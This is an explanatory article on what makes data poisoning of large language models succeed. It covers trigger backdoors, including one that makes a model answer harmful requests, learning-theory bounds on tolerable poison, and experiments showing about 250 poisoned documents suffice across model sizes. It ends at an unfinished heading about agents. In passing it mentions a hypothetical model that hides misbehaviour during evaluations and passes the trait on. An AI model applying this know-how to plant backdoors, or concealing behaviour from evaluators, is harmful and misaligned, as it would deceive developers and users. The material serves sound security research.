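# What makes data poisoning attacks on large language models succeed

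## What a poisoning attack is and what a theory of its success must explain

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker writes or alters some training examples, somebody else trains a model on them along with a great deal of ordinary data, and the model then behaves in a way the attacker chose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters and image classifiers. Large language models have made poisoning a more pressing problem because they learn from more text than anyone could read, most of it written by strangers.

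Researchers have made many such attacks work in the laboratory. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found 65 relevant papers. Researchers understand much less about why the attacks work, and why a few hundred documents are enough in one experiment while another needs a large part of the training set. Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. The success of data poisoning is hard to explain because the attacker has no such control and depends on somebody else's training run.

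### How a language model is trained, and where strangers' text gets in

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training means running examples through the model and adjusting the weights slightly so that its outputs better match the examples. Developers do this in stages, which differ in the form of the examples and in who wrote them.

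Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict each next token in ordinary documents. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages, the resulting base model holds nearly everything the model will ever know, but it only continues text and does not answer questions. The Allen Institute for AI published all the data for its Olmo 3 family of models, which illustrates the scale. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then 50 or 100 billion more to train the model on long documents.

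Nobody can check that much text by hand, and anyone can publish on the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) described two ways for an outsider to guarantee a place in widely used datasets, while noting that no real attack on such a dataset had come to light. Most routes offer no guarantee. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from a public web crawl. In simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers apply. Multiplied together, that makes about 0.13%. It sounds negligible, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. (The comparison flatters the attacker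 somewhat, since it supposes a comment on every page that would take one.)

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. Preference training comes after that and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. Some developers train a separate "reward model" on these labels and use it to score the language model's answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others train the language model directly on the pairs. Many developers now add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, for instance by running code the model wrote.

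These later stages need far less data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Of these, 302,406 examples and 30,248 pairs come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary people and a chatbot. So strangers wrote at least the prompts for about one in seven fine-tuning examples and one in five preference pairs.

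How far an attacker could exploit this is less clear. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats attacks after pretraining as requiring access that an ordinary web user lacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of fine-tuning data, because organisations typically collect it from crowdworkers and open-source communities and struggle to vet it. Both may be right about different developers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest that a hired contractor could be the attacker, but concede that the practicality of this has been studied less than that of poisoning through the web. Even where a program does the grading, strangers' text can enter with the tasks if the developer collects them from public sources. The exposure also continues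 after release, because developers keep gathering user feedback and fine-tuning their models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

### Three aims

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase or some other feature of the input. For example, a model might answer in English as usual but switch to German whenever a message contains a particular rare phrase. Souly and colleagues used a backdoor of this kind in some of their experiments, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

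A broad shift needs no trigger. A model poisoned to favour pears might recommend them over apples slightly more often than it otherwise would, in any conversation about fruit. Graf and colleagues tested a commercial version, in which the poison favoured one company over a competitor, for example one of the carmakers Citroën and Renault over the other.

General degradation makes the model worse at everything, like an assistant whose spelling gets worse in every reply. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because the attacker wants to make the system unusable. The early attacks on spam filters worked this way, making the filter flag so much legitimate mail that it became useless.

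Some attacks seem to fit two categories. Souly and colleagues also planted a behaviour in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger. The output looks like degradation, but the attack is a backdoor because the model works normally without the trigger. NIST separately lists "targeted" poisoning, in which the attacker wants a wrong response to a few particular inputs. That too can count as a backdoor, whose trigger is something already in the user's question. Fendley and colleagues call this case an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker adds nothing to the input.

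### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the fraction of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average:

ASR = (1/m) Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here M is the poisoned model, x₁ to xₘ are the test inputs with the trigger, yᵢ is the correct answer to the i-th input, and F is a scoring rule the attacker chooses. F is 1 for success, 0 for failure, and in between for partial success, such as an answer that is only mildly insulting when the attacker wanted an insult.

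For a backdoor, clean accuracy is the fraction of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same fraction for inputs that contain something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. It measures how precisely the model has learned to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the t-th token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than fluent prose. In their gibberish experiments, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful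 attack.

Suppose now that the attacker wants the German backdoor. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy | Rise in perplexity with trigger | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 99% | 98% | 2 | Fluent German after the trigger, English otherwise |
| B | 97% | 99% | 15% | 2 | German after the trigger and after most phrases like it |
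| C | 97% | 3% | 3% | 0 | German all the time |
| D | 97% | 99% | 98% | 240 | German words in scrambled order after the trigger |
| E | 1% | 99% | 99% | 0 | English all the time |

Only model A behaves as the attacker intended, but the attack success rate does not distinguish it from B, C or D. Model E, on which the attack failed completely, matches A on clean accuracy and does slightly better on near-trigger accuracy. Perplexity distinguishes D from the others, but whether a large rise counts as success depends on the attacker's aim, and an attacker who wanted unreadable output would prefer D to A. Another criterion is persistence, the survival of the behaviour through later training on clean data. Fendley and colleagues measure it by taking the attack success rate again after that training, and model A's rate could then be 97% or zero.

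Broad shifts must be measured differently, since there is no trigger to add or remove. Graf and colleagues gave each model 20 pairs of completions that it had not seen in training, identical except that the company names were swapped, and counted how often it gave the higher probability to the one favouring the attacker's company. An unpoisoned model may already lean towards one carmaker, so this score means little unless it is compared with a clean model's. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering out poison, includes this comparison in its definition of success. An attack succeeds if the poison raises J, a measure of how well the model meets the attacker's objective, by at least some positive amount κ. Somebody still has to choose κ, and setting it too low can make a failed attack count as a success.

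Developers' usual benchmarks tend to reveal general degradation, as NIST notes, but they can miss a well-made backdoor or shift. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning. Poisoning 2% of the data raised the attack's success rate from 0% on clean data to over 80%, while benchmark performance barely changed.

### The training set as a mixture

A convenient way to describe poisoned training data is as a mixture of two sources:

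(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of clean examples, which gives the probability of each kind of text the developer would have collected anyway. Q is the distribution of poisoned examples. ε (epsilon) is the probability that any one training example comes from Q, so if ε is 0.001, about one example in a thousand is poisoned. The attacker can choose Q freely, has some influence over ε, and usually has no control over P. Each training stage has its own version of the formula, so ε may be small but positive in pretraining and zero in every later stage.

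Epsilon is the poison share, the poisoned fraction of all the training data. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples. It does not appear in the formula, which does not specify how many examples the developer draws. If a developer doubles the clean data and the attacker adds nothing, the count stays the same and the share falls by about half. To keep the share constant, the attacker would have to write twice as much poisoned data. The AI company Anthropic objects to earlier pretraining experiments on this ground, arguing that because larger models train on more data, a fixed percentage soon implies more poisoned text than would ever exist in reality. The share also depends on the unit used to measure it. Graf and colleagues compute it in tokens, so a long poisoned document counts for more than a short one, whereas a share computed in documents counts them equally.

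### What a theory would have to supply

A general theory of poisoning would have to state which properties of the clean data, the poison, the model and the training procedure are sufficient for an attack to succeed to at least a certain degree. The theory has to cover cases that nobody has tried, and its conditions have to be checkable. The claim that an attack works if the model learns to respond to the trigger is true but not useful, because it only restates what it means for the attack to work.

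The theory would also need a mechanism that explains how the poisoned examples change the model so that the behaviour appears, and why the clean examples fail to prevent it. A condition for success can be correct without explaining this. *TraceGuard* states that its inequality gives the required rise in J but not how the poisoned samples together produce it. The success rate does not reveal the mechanism either. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction-tuned models, includes poison that pushes models to mention years and poison that pushes them to mention people's names. Ten poisoned examples containing seven different years led models to use 39 different years on average, and 82% of the items they produced had never occurred in the poison. With names, the models used only four to nine and kept returning to the two or three they had seen. The models seem to have learned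 a category in the first case and memorised a few items in the second. Predicting what a poisoned model will do on a new question requires knowing which of these happened.

Finally, a theory should predict an attack's success before training. Given the data mixture, the model, the training procedure and the attacker's aim, it should produce a number that can then be tested against the training run. A curve fitted to finished experiments is weaker evidence because the results were already known when it was drawn. A theory could meet this requirement without explaining the mechanism, for example if a formula fitted to small models predicted the results for large ones. A correct explanation could also be too vague to yield a number.

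A finding that N examples were enough in one experiment is a single observation. It holds for one model, one training recipe, one set of clean data, one way of writing the poison and one threshold for success, and it does not show which of these mattered. A smaller number might also have worked. In *PoisonForge*, changing how the poisoned examples were written, but not their aim, roughly doubled the attack success rate across all the models. Souly and colleagues varied both the model and the amount of clean data, and found 250 documents sufficient throughout. But they caution that they covered a narrow range of backdoors and did not test whether those would survive realistic post-training.

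In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) challenged the field to close this gap. In their view, most poisoning papers are versions of one controlled experiment, which measures how much of a certain kind of change to the data is needed to produce a particular change in the model. The results have not yielded a general rule. They write that they cannot predict the smallest amount of poison needed to achieve any given attack aim.

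Part of the difficulty is that the "amount" of poison has no agreed definition. Draganov and colleagues use the term "mass" for roughly how far the training set departs from a normal one, and ask whether it has a standard unit. One candidate is total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. By the mixture formula, the distance between the poisoned mixture and P is ε times the distance between Q and P. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, this distance shrinks towards zero as the clean data grows, whether or not the attack keeps working. Another candidate is the number of poisoned examples, but this weights a page of gibberish and a faintly slanted sentence equally.

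The attacker's aim is no easier to measure. Without a scale for how hard a behaviour is to train into a model, nobody can properly test whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Draganov and colleagues give the example of a model that misbehaves, hides this during evaluations and tries to pass the trait on to its successor. They report that people usually say such an aim "seems hard to do", but that nobody can define "hard".

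## How much corrupted data any learner can tolerate

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples, has exact answers for how large the share of poisoned data can get before every learner fails, regardless of its design, computing power or training set size. This question is close to the one Draganov and colleagues left open, but the answers apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and not to models that write text. A learner here is any procedure that turns a training set into a rule for labelling new inputs. A hypothesis class is the set of rules under consideration, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two.

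### Two worlds with the same training data

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model of the attacker in 1985. Each time the learner draws an example, it gets a clean one with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it gets whatever the attacker likes. The attacker has unlimited computing power and full information about the true rule and the learner's internal state. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below e in this model only if

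ε < e/(1 + e)

The guarantee has to cover every true rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, and the error has to be below e on each of the two labels separately. The theorem applies to classes containing two rules that agree on one input of each label and disagree on two others, in opposite directions. Nearly every class of interest contains two such rules.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical training data but require different answers. In an invented example of a mail filter, e is 10%, so the limit is 0.1/1.1, or one example in eleven. People always want letters and never want scams. In world A they also want invoices but not newsletters, and in world B they want newsletters but not invoices. In each world, whichever of the two people want makes up a tenth of the wanted mail, and the other makes up a tenth of the unwanted mail.

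| Examples in the training set | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 letters labelled "wanted" | clean | clean |
| 100 invoices labelled "wanted" | clean | poisoned |
| 100 newsletters labelled "wanted" | poisoned | clean |
| 900 scams labelled "unwanted" | clean | clean |
| 100 newsletters labelled "unwanted" | clean | poisoned |
| 100 invoices labelled "unwanted" | poisoned | clean |

In both worlds, the attacker wrote 200 of the 2,200 examples. A filter that accepts invoices and blocks newsletters makes no errors in world A, but in world B it blocks a tenth of the wanted mail and lets through a tenth of the unwanted mail. In either world, accepting both kinds lets through a tenth of the unwanted mail, and blocking both kinds blocks a tenth of the wanted mail. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

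Learners can also come fairly close to this limit. Kearns and Li showed that if ε is below e/4, a learner succeeds with high probability by choosing a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample. So an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error of about 1%, but cannot force an error of 10% on a learner of this kind.

A rule that tossed a coin for every invoice and newsletter would make only half as many mistakes, 5% in each world. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised rules can achieve this improvement in general. The lowest error any learner can guarantee is ε/(1 − ε) for deterministic rules and half of that for randomised ones. Kearns and Li remark that all their results carry over to randomised rules, but the constant in this theorem does not. Attackers who see the clean data before choosing which examples to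 overwrite are somewhat stronger. Blanc gives limits against them of 2ε for deterministic rules and 1.5ε for randomised ones, if the learner must handle any distribution of inputs.

### Attacks on a single input

The attacker discussed so far wants to raise the learner's average error. An attacker with a single target, such as getting a bank's model to approve one particular loan, can concentrate the poison on that target. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the test input in advance and may replace up to a fraction ε of the training set. It measures the probability, over random training sets and test inputs, that some permitted replacement makes the learner wrong on that input.

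Their answer depends on the VC dimension d, a standard measure of a hypothesis class's capacity. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, since they can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. If some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to εd. Hanneke and colleagues proved that some learner keeps the error below a constant times εd on every such distribution. They also proved that for every nontrivial class, there is a distribution on which no learner can get its error below the lesser of 1% and a smaller constant times εd.

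A made-up case shows where d comes from. Suppose a training set of 100,000 examples includes 50 rare inputs with unrelated labels, and each input appears about 100 times, or 0.1% of the set. The attacker may also change 0.1% of the set, which is 100 examples. If the attacker knows which input will come up at test time, they can relabel half of its appearances, and the learner can only guess. All 50 inputs are vulnerable to this, and together they make up 5% of the test inputs, so the error is about 2.5%. Without that knowledge, the attacker can spoil only about two of the inputs, for an error of about 0.1%.

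The learner that achieves the guarantee cuts the training set into blocks, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. With these numbers it would use about 700 blocks of 143 examples. The attacker's 100 replacements can affect at most 100 of the 700 models. But each model learns from only 143 examples, and the higher the class's capacity, the worse the models perform.

Few tasks have a rule that fits perfectly, and language is not one of them, since a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases the attacker can add an error of order √(εd) to the best rule's own, and that a randomised learner can limit the added error to about that amount. In the example, εd is 0.05 but its square root is 0.22, so, constants aside, noise in the labels helps the attacker a good deal.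 The attacker again gains by concentrating the poison. If d inputs are equally common, each gets 1/d of the data, and an attacker who puts all the poison on one input controls a fraction εd of the examples of that input. This fraction is the relevant share, the poisoned fraction of the training examples that bear on the same kind of input.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Inputs that are harder to learn should be easier to poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a formula for this. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any plausible learner gets a particular input right with some fixed probability. Under this conjecture, no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Beyond that number, which can include removed examples as well as inserted ones, the attacker can reduce the learner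 to guessing. The intuition is that with N/n poisoned examples, a random sample of n training examples contains about one of them, so no learner can count on finding n clean ones.

Wang and colleagues verified the pattern in three simple tasks. The first is pure memorisation of m unrelated, equally common inputs. A learner needs on the order of m examples before it sees the input in question, and each input appears about N/m times, so an attacker has to override roughly N/m examples. In the second, the learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. In the third, the classes are shaped like overlapping bell curves. The formula is a conjecture for every other task, though Wang and colleagues support it with a general argument. If two distributions are a total variation distance D apart, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/D examples to distinguish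 them, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing DN examples on average.

The argument gives only a minimum for the number of clean examples a learner needs, and the true number can be much higher. Suppose an input has the label "yes" 51% of the time and "no" otherwise. The distance from the reverse case is 0.02, which gives a minimum on the order of 50 examples, but a learner needs about 4,100 to identify the more common label with 90% confidence. In a training set of a million examples, the conjecture therefore puts the lethal dose at around 240. Yet "yes" leads by about 20,000, so a simple majority count would still be correct after thousands of poisoned examples. The mismatch grows as the labels get closer to even, so the conjecture, as literally stated, cannot be right for labels this noisy. The lemma for bell curves also gives only a minimum for the clean data, and *What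 Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the other two cases as rigorously proved. It also warns that the conjecture may overestimate the power of attacks on many inputs at once, since each input might need its own poison.

The converse is better supported. A vote among models trained on separate blocks of data tolerates on the order of N/n poisoned examples, as long as each block is large enough to learn from. Wang and colleagues used data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) to help each model learn from less data. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could provably withstand on a standard set of small photographs, and more than tripled it on traffic signs.

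### Why theorists count in shares

The limit on average error depends on ε but not on the size of the training set, because every example is assumed to be an independent draw from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Even unlimited data would reveal only the mixture, and the learner would still have to work out which part of it is P. The formula holds ε constant, so it does not cover attacks with a fixed number of poisoned examples, whose share shrinks as the training set grows.

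Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, proved that a vanishing share is harmless to a suitable learner, even when the attacker targets one input. Any class that is learnable without an attacker remains learnable if the amount of poison grows more slowly than the data. If it grows in proportion, there are classes for which the attacker can push the error towards 100%. Their simplest robust learner trains on a small random sample. With 100 poisoned examples in a million, it would pick 100 examples, and the chance of including any poison is at most 1%. (The attacker must not be able to foresee the random choice.)

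*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for generating text. In its model, an algorithm receives an endless sequence of strings from an unknown language on a known list, mixed with some strings that don't belong to the language. The algorithm must eventually produce only new strings that do belong. This is possible for every countable list of languages if and only if the contaminated fraction of the sequence tends to zero, which still allows infinitely many bad strings. The requirement is weak, however, because an algorithm can meet it while producing only a tiny part of the language. If the algorithm must also cover a fixed fraction of the language, even a vanishing share of contamination can make the task impossible.

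Kearns and Li found that a lack of negative examples can make a learner much more fragile. Suppose a learner must find a rule that accepts an input only if it has every attribute on some list. With 101 possible attributes and only positive examples, the share of corrupted data it can tolerate falls below e/100, where e is the error rate it is allowed. Pretraining is similar in that the model sees text people wrote, without a matching supply of text labelled as wrong.

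These results gave researchers good reason to describe attacks by the share of training data they corrupt. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, which is consistent with the theorem of Gao and colleagues. The theorem shows that some learner can withstand a constant number of corrupted examples, but that learner discards almost all its data or splits it among many separate models. Developers of language models instead train one model on all their data.

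### Backdoors hardly affect average error

Kearns and Li measure error on the clean distribution, arguing that a learner can safely ignore inputs that almost never occur. This is reasonable unless an attacker supplies those inputs on purpose. If a trigger appears in one clean input in a billion, a backdoor that works every time adds at most a billionth to the model's average error. A model can therefore meet a guarantee of 1% error, or even 0.0001%, and still contain a perfectly reliable backdoor. The attacker also doesn't need a share of poisoned data anywhere near the limit, because the attack doesn't have to raise the average error.

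Hanneke and colleagues get closer by letting the attacker choose a target, but they too draw that target from the clean distribution, and they treat backdoors as a separate kind of attack that also alters inputs at test time. The Lethal Dose Conjecture applies to individual inputs, so it could be applied to an input with a trigger. A learner that ignores the trigger needs no more data for this input than for the same input without it, so n is small and the tolerance given by the formula is high. But that tolerance is an upper limit for the best possible learner. Ordinary training, which fits whatever is in the data, may fail with a tiny fraction of that much poison.

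### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a backdoor is possible. Their attacker takes ordinary examples with one of two labels, adds a trigger that does not change the correct label, gives them the other label and inserts them into the training set. The attack succeeds if, however much clean data there is, the learner can fit all the clean and poisoned data without error and the resulting model mislabels nearly all new inputs that contain the trigger.

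Whether a backdoor exists depends on memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate regions of the input space that rules from the hypothesis class can label in every combination while still agreeing with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor exists if this capacity is at least one, counting only regions that a permitted trigger can reach. If it is zero, no backdoor meets their definition.

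In a simple example, inputs have two coordinates, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂, which is always zero in clean data. The correct label is the sign of x₁. A linear classifier computes the sign of x₁ + wx₂, and the clean data do not constrain w because x₂ is always zero. An attacker can add inputs with negative x₁, set x₂ to 1 as a trigger, and label them "positive". To fit these inputs, the learner must increase w. Once w exceeds 1, the classifier labels every input with the trigger positive, and its predictions on clean inputs stay the same. In general, if the clean data occupy only s of the classifier's D dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least D − s. If the clean data fill a solid region around the origin and the classifier's dividing line has to pass through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any tilt of the line mislabels some clean inputs.

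Manoj and Blum prove that a certain number of poisoned examples is sufficient to plant a backdoor. That number depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can be vanishingly small. By 2021, then, there was a theoretical case for measuring poison by count rather than by fraction in settings where the clean data do not oppose the backdoor.

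### Do language models meet the conditions?

Spare capacity is the easiest condition to believe, because a language model has billions of weights and nearly all possible strings of tokens never occur in its training data. This leaves a lot of room for behaviour that clean text does not test. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that some of the more accurate image classifiers, such as convolutional networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and suggested that memorising the data might be the reason. This evidence is suggestive at best, since their attacks used no triggers.

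The requirement that a backdoor cause no extra errors on clean data is harder to satisfy. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, it also appears in clean documents, and a model with the backdoor behaves wrongly on them. Under this strict definition, there may then be no capacity for a backdoor and no successful attack. In practice, an attacker would accept one extra mistake in a million clean inputs, so a memorisation capacity of zero gives little protection. The theorem also has no graded version that a developer could use to estimate how much protection to expect as the trigger becomes more common.

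The theory also assumes two labels and a true rule that gives every input exactly one of them. Some language-model behaviours, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request, can be made to fit this form, but open-ended text has no single correct continuation. Manoj and Blum's assumption that the learner finds a rule with no errors on its training set fits even worse. Pretraining leaves the model uncertain about most next tokens, and no amount of training could remove the uncertainty in language itself. Fine-tuning a large model repeatedly on a small dataset comes closer to meeting this assumption.

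The choice of training rule can also change the result. Manoj and Blum show that if a linear learner must keep clean examples a certain distance from its dividing line, and the trigger moves inputs by no more than that distance, enough poison makes a perfect fit impossible. The failure to fit is then a sign that something is wrong with the data. The hypothesis class still contains the backdoored rule, but the distance requirement rules it out. Similarly, weights that would produce a backdoor may exist for a neural network, but gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, may never reach them. Whether it does depends on how the trigger changes the input and how the network learns, which can be studied directly in solvable models of triggers.

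These bounds are also too loose to be useful for language models. For standard neural networks, the VC dimension d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. If d is one billion and the poisoned share ε is one in a million, εd is 1,000, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Ignoring constants, Manoj and Blum's proof gives around ten billion poisoned examples as sufficient for a 90% success rate, while Souly and colleagues needed 250.

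## Whether the number of poisoned examples or their share decides success

Testing whether the number of poisoned examples or their share decides an attack's success requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned examples the same. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies of attacks after pretraining had not done this, and often reported only the ratio of poisoned to clean data. The main earlier study of attacks during pretraining gave the attacker 0.1% of the data and trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

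### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data amount. For each combination they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each version with three random seeds.

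These runs used the gibberish backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful runs, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 by the end of training, above the threshold of 50.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.0035%. The largest trained on 260 billion, of which it is 0.00016%. The same division for all eight training sets gives:

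| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half) | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

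If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, and 250 poisoned documents were only just enough for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the largest model would need about 5,400 poisoned documents.

The larger models were also trained on more data, so comparing the smallest and largest models changes two things at once. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the additional clean data. The runs with half and double the data varied the amount of clean data fourfold while keeping the model the same, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them. This is direct evidence that the amount of clean data matters little, but only over a fourfold range and for the two smaller model sizes. Over the full range, 250 poisoned documents were enough when model size and data grew together, which is how developers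 usually scale up.

The experiment also cannot show that the required number is exactly constant. It lies between 100 and 250 for every model, so it could have risen by up to 2.5 times without changing which runs succeeded. A requirement that grew with the fourth root of the data, for instance, would rise only 2.2 times between 12 billion and 260 billion tokens. Measurements during training narrow the possibilities somewhat. In the runs with 500 documents, models of all sizes had similar results after seeing the same number of poisoned documents, and the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout. Even if the requirement does grow this slowly, the growth would give developers little protection. Going from 260 billion tokens to the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3 would roughly double the requirement again, whereas a fixed share would multiply it by 23.

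### How the poison is spread over training

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their next experiments on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training the version with 6.9 billion weights from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Unlike a backdoor that produces gibberish, this one requires the model to keep writing sensible text.

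The number of poisoned examples again predicted success. In runs with poison shares between 0.1% and 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, even though the models with lower shares had seen far more clean text by that point.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. A batch is the group of examples a model trains on before each adjustment of its weights (a gradient step). The batches here held 1,024 examples, and in one set of runs the poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues guess that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A thousand poisoned examples are spread over about ten steps at a density of 10%, but only about two at 50%.

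If this guess is right, the number of poisoned documents is partly a proxy for the number of training steps that include poison. When poison is so sparse that hardly any batch contains two poisoned documents, the two numbers are nearly equal, and experiments like the main pretraining runs can't separate their effects. Poison in a real pretraining attack would presumably be just as sparse. The difference could matter more in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and poison can fill much of a batch.

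The amount of clean data Pythia had seen before the poison made no difference. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on only poisoned examples, at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). All three copies had a high attack success rate after four batches. Those batches contained 4,096 poisoned examples, many more than 250, but this experiment tested a different behaviour and the researchers were not looking for the smallest number that would work.

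### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wanted a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The same experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same pattern, but that model needed more poisoned examples.

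The training data in these runs contained harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request with the trigger gets a harmful answer. There were always exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a model that saw 100 poisoned examples also saw 100 refusals, and the rest of its data was harmless requests. The poison's share of all the training data fell about a hundredfold across the runs, but its share of the harmful requests, which is the relevant share here, stayed at one half. The runs show that harmless requests do not dilute this poison, but they did not test whether a much larger number of refusals, such as 10,000, would.

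Another experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo did not have this limitation. It planted the German backdoor in a dataset of questions and answers, where the clean examples were like the poisoned ones but had no trigger and were answered in English. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. This is better evidence than the refusal experiment that the number of poisoned examples decides success, though cost limited most tests on the largest dataset to a single run.

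Souly and colleagues also had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo it found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in the data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The formula for Llama adds three or four, and the one for Pythia does not contain n at all. These formulas summarise the results and should not be taken for laws, since slightly different data could have produced different ones.

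Other features of the training mattered much more than the amount of clean data. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, dividing GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough but 20 were not. With this ordering, the attack needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000, so earlier clean data made Llama harder to poison, though it did not do so for Pythia. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

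### A higher threshold for an agent

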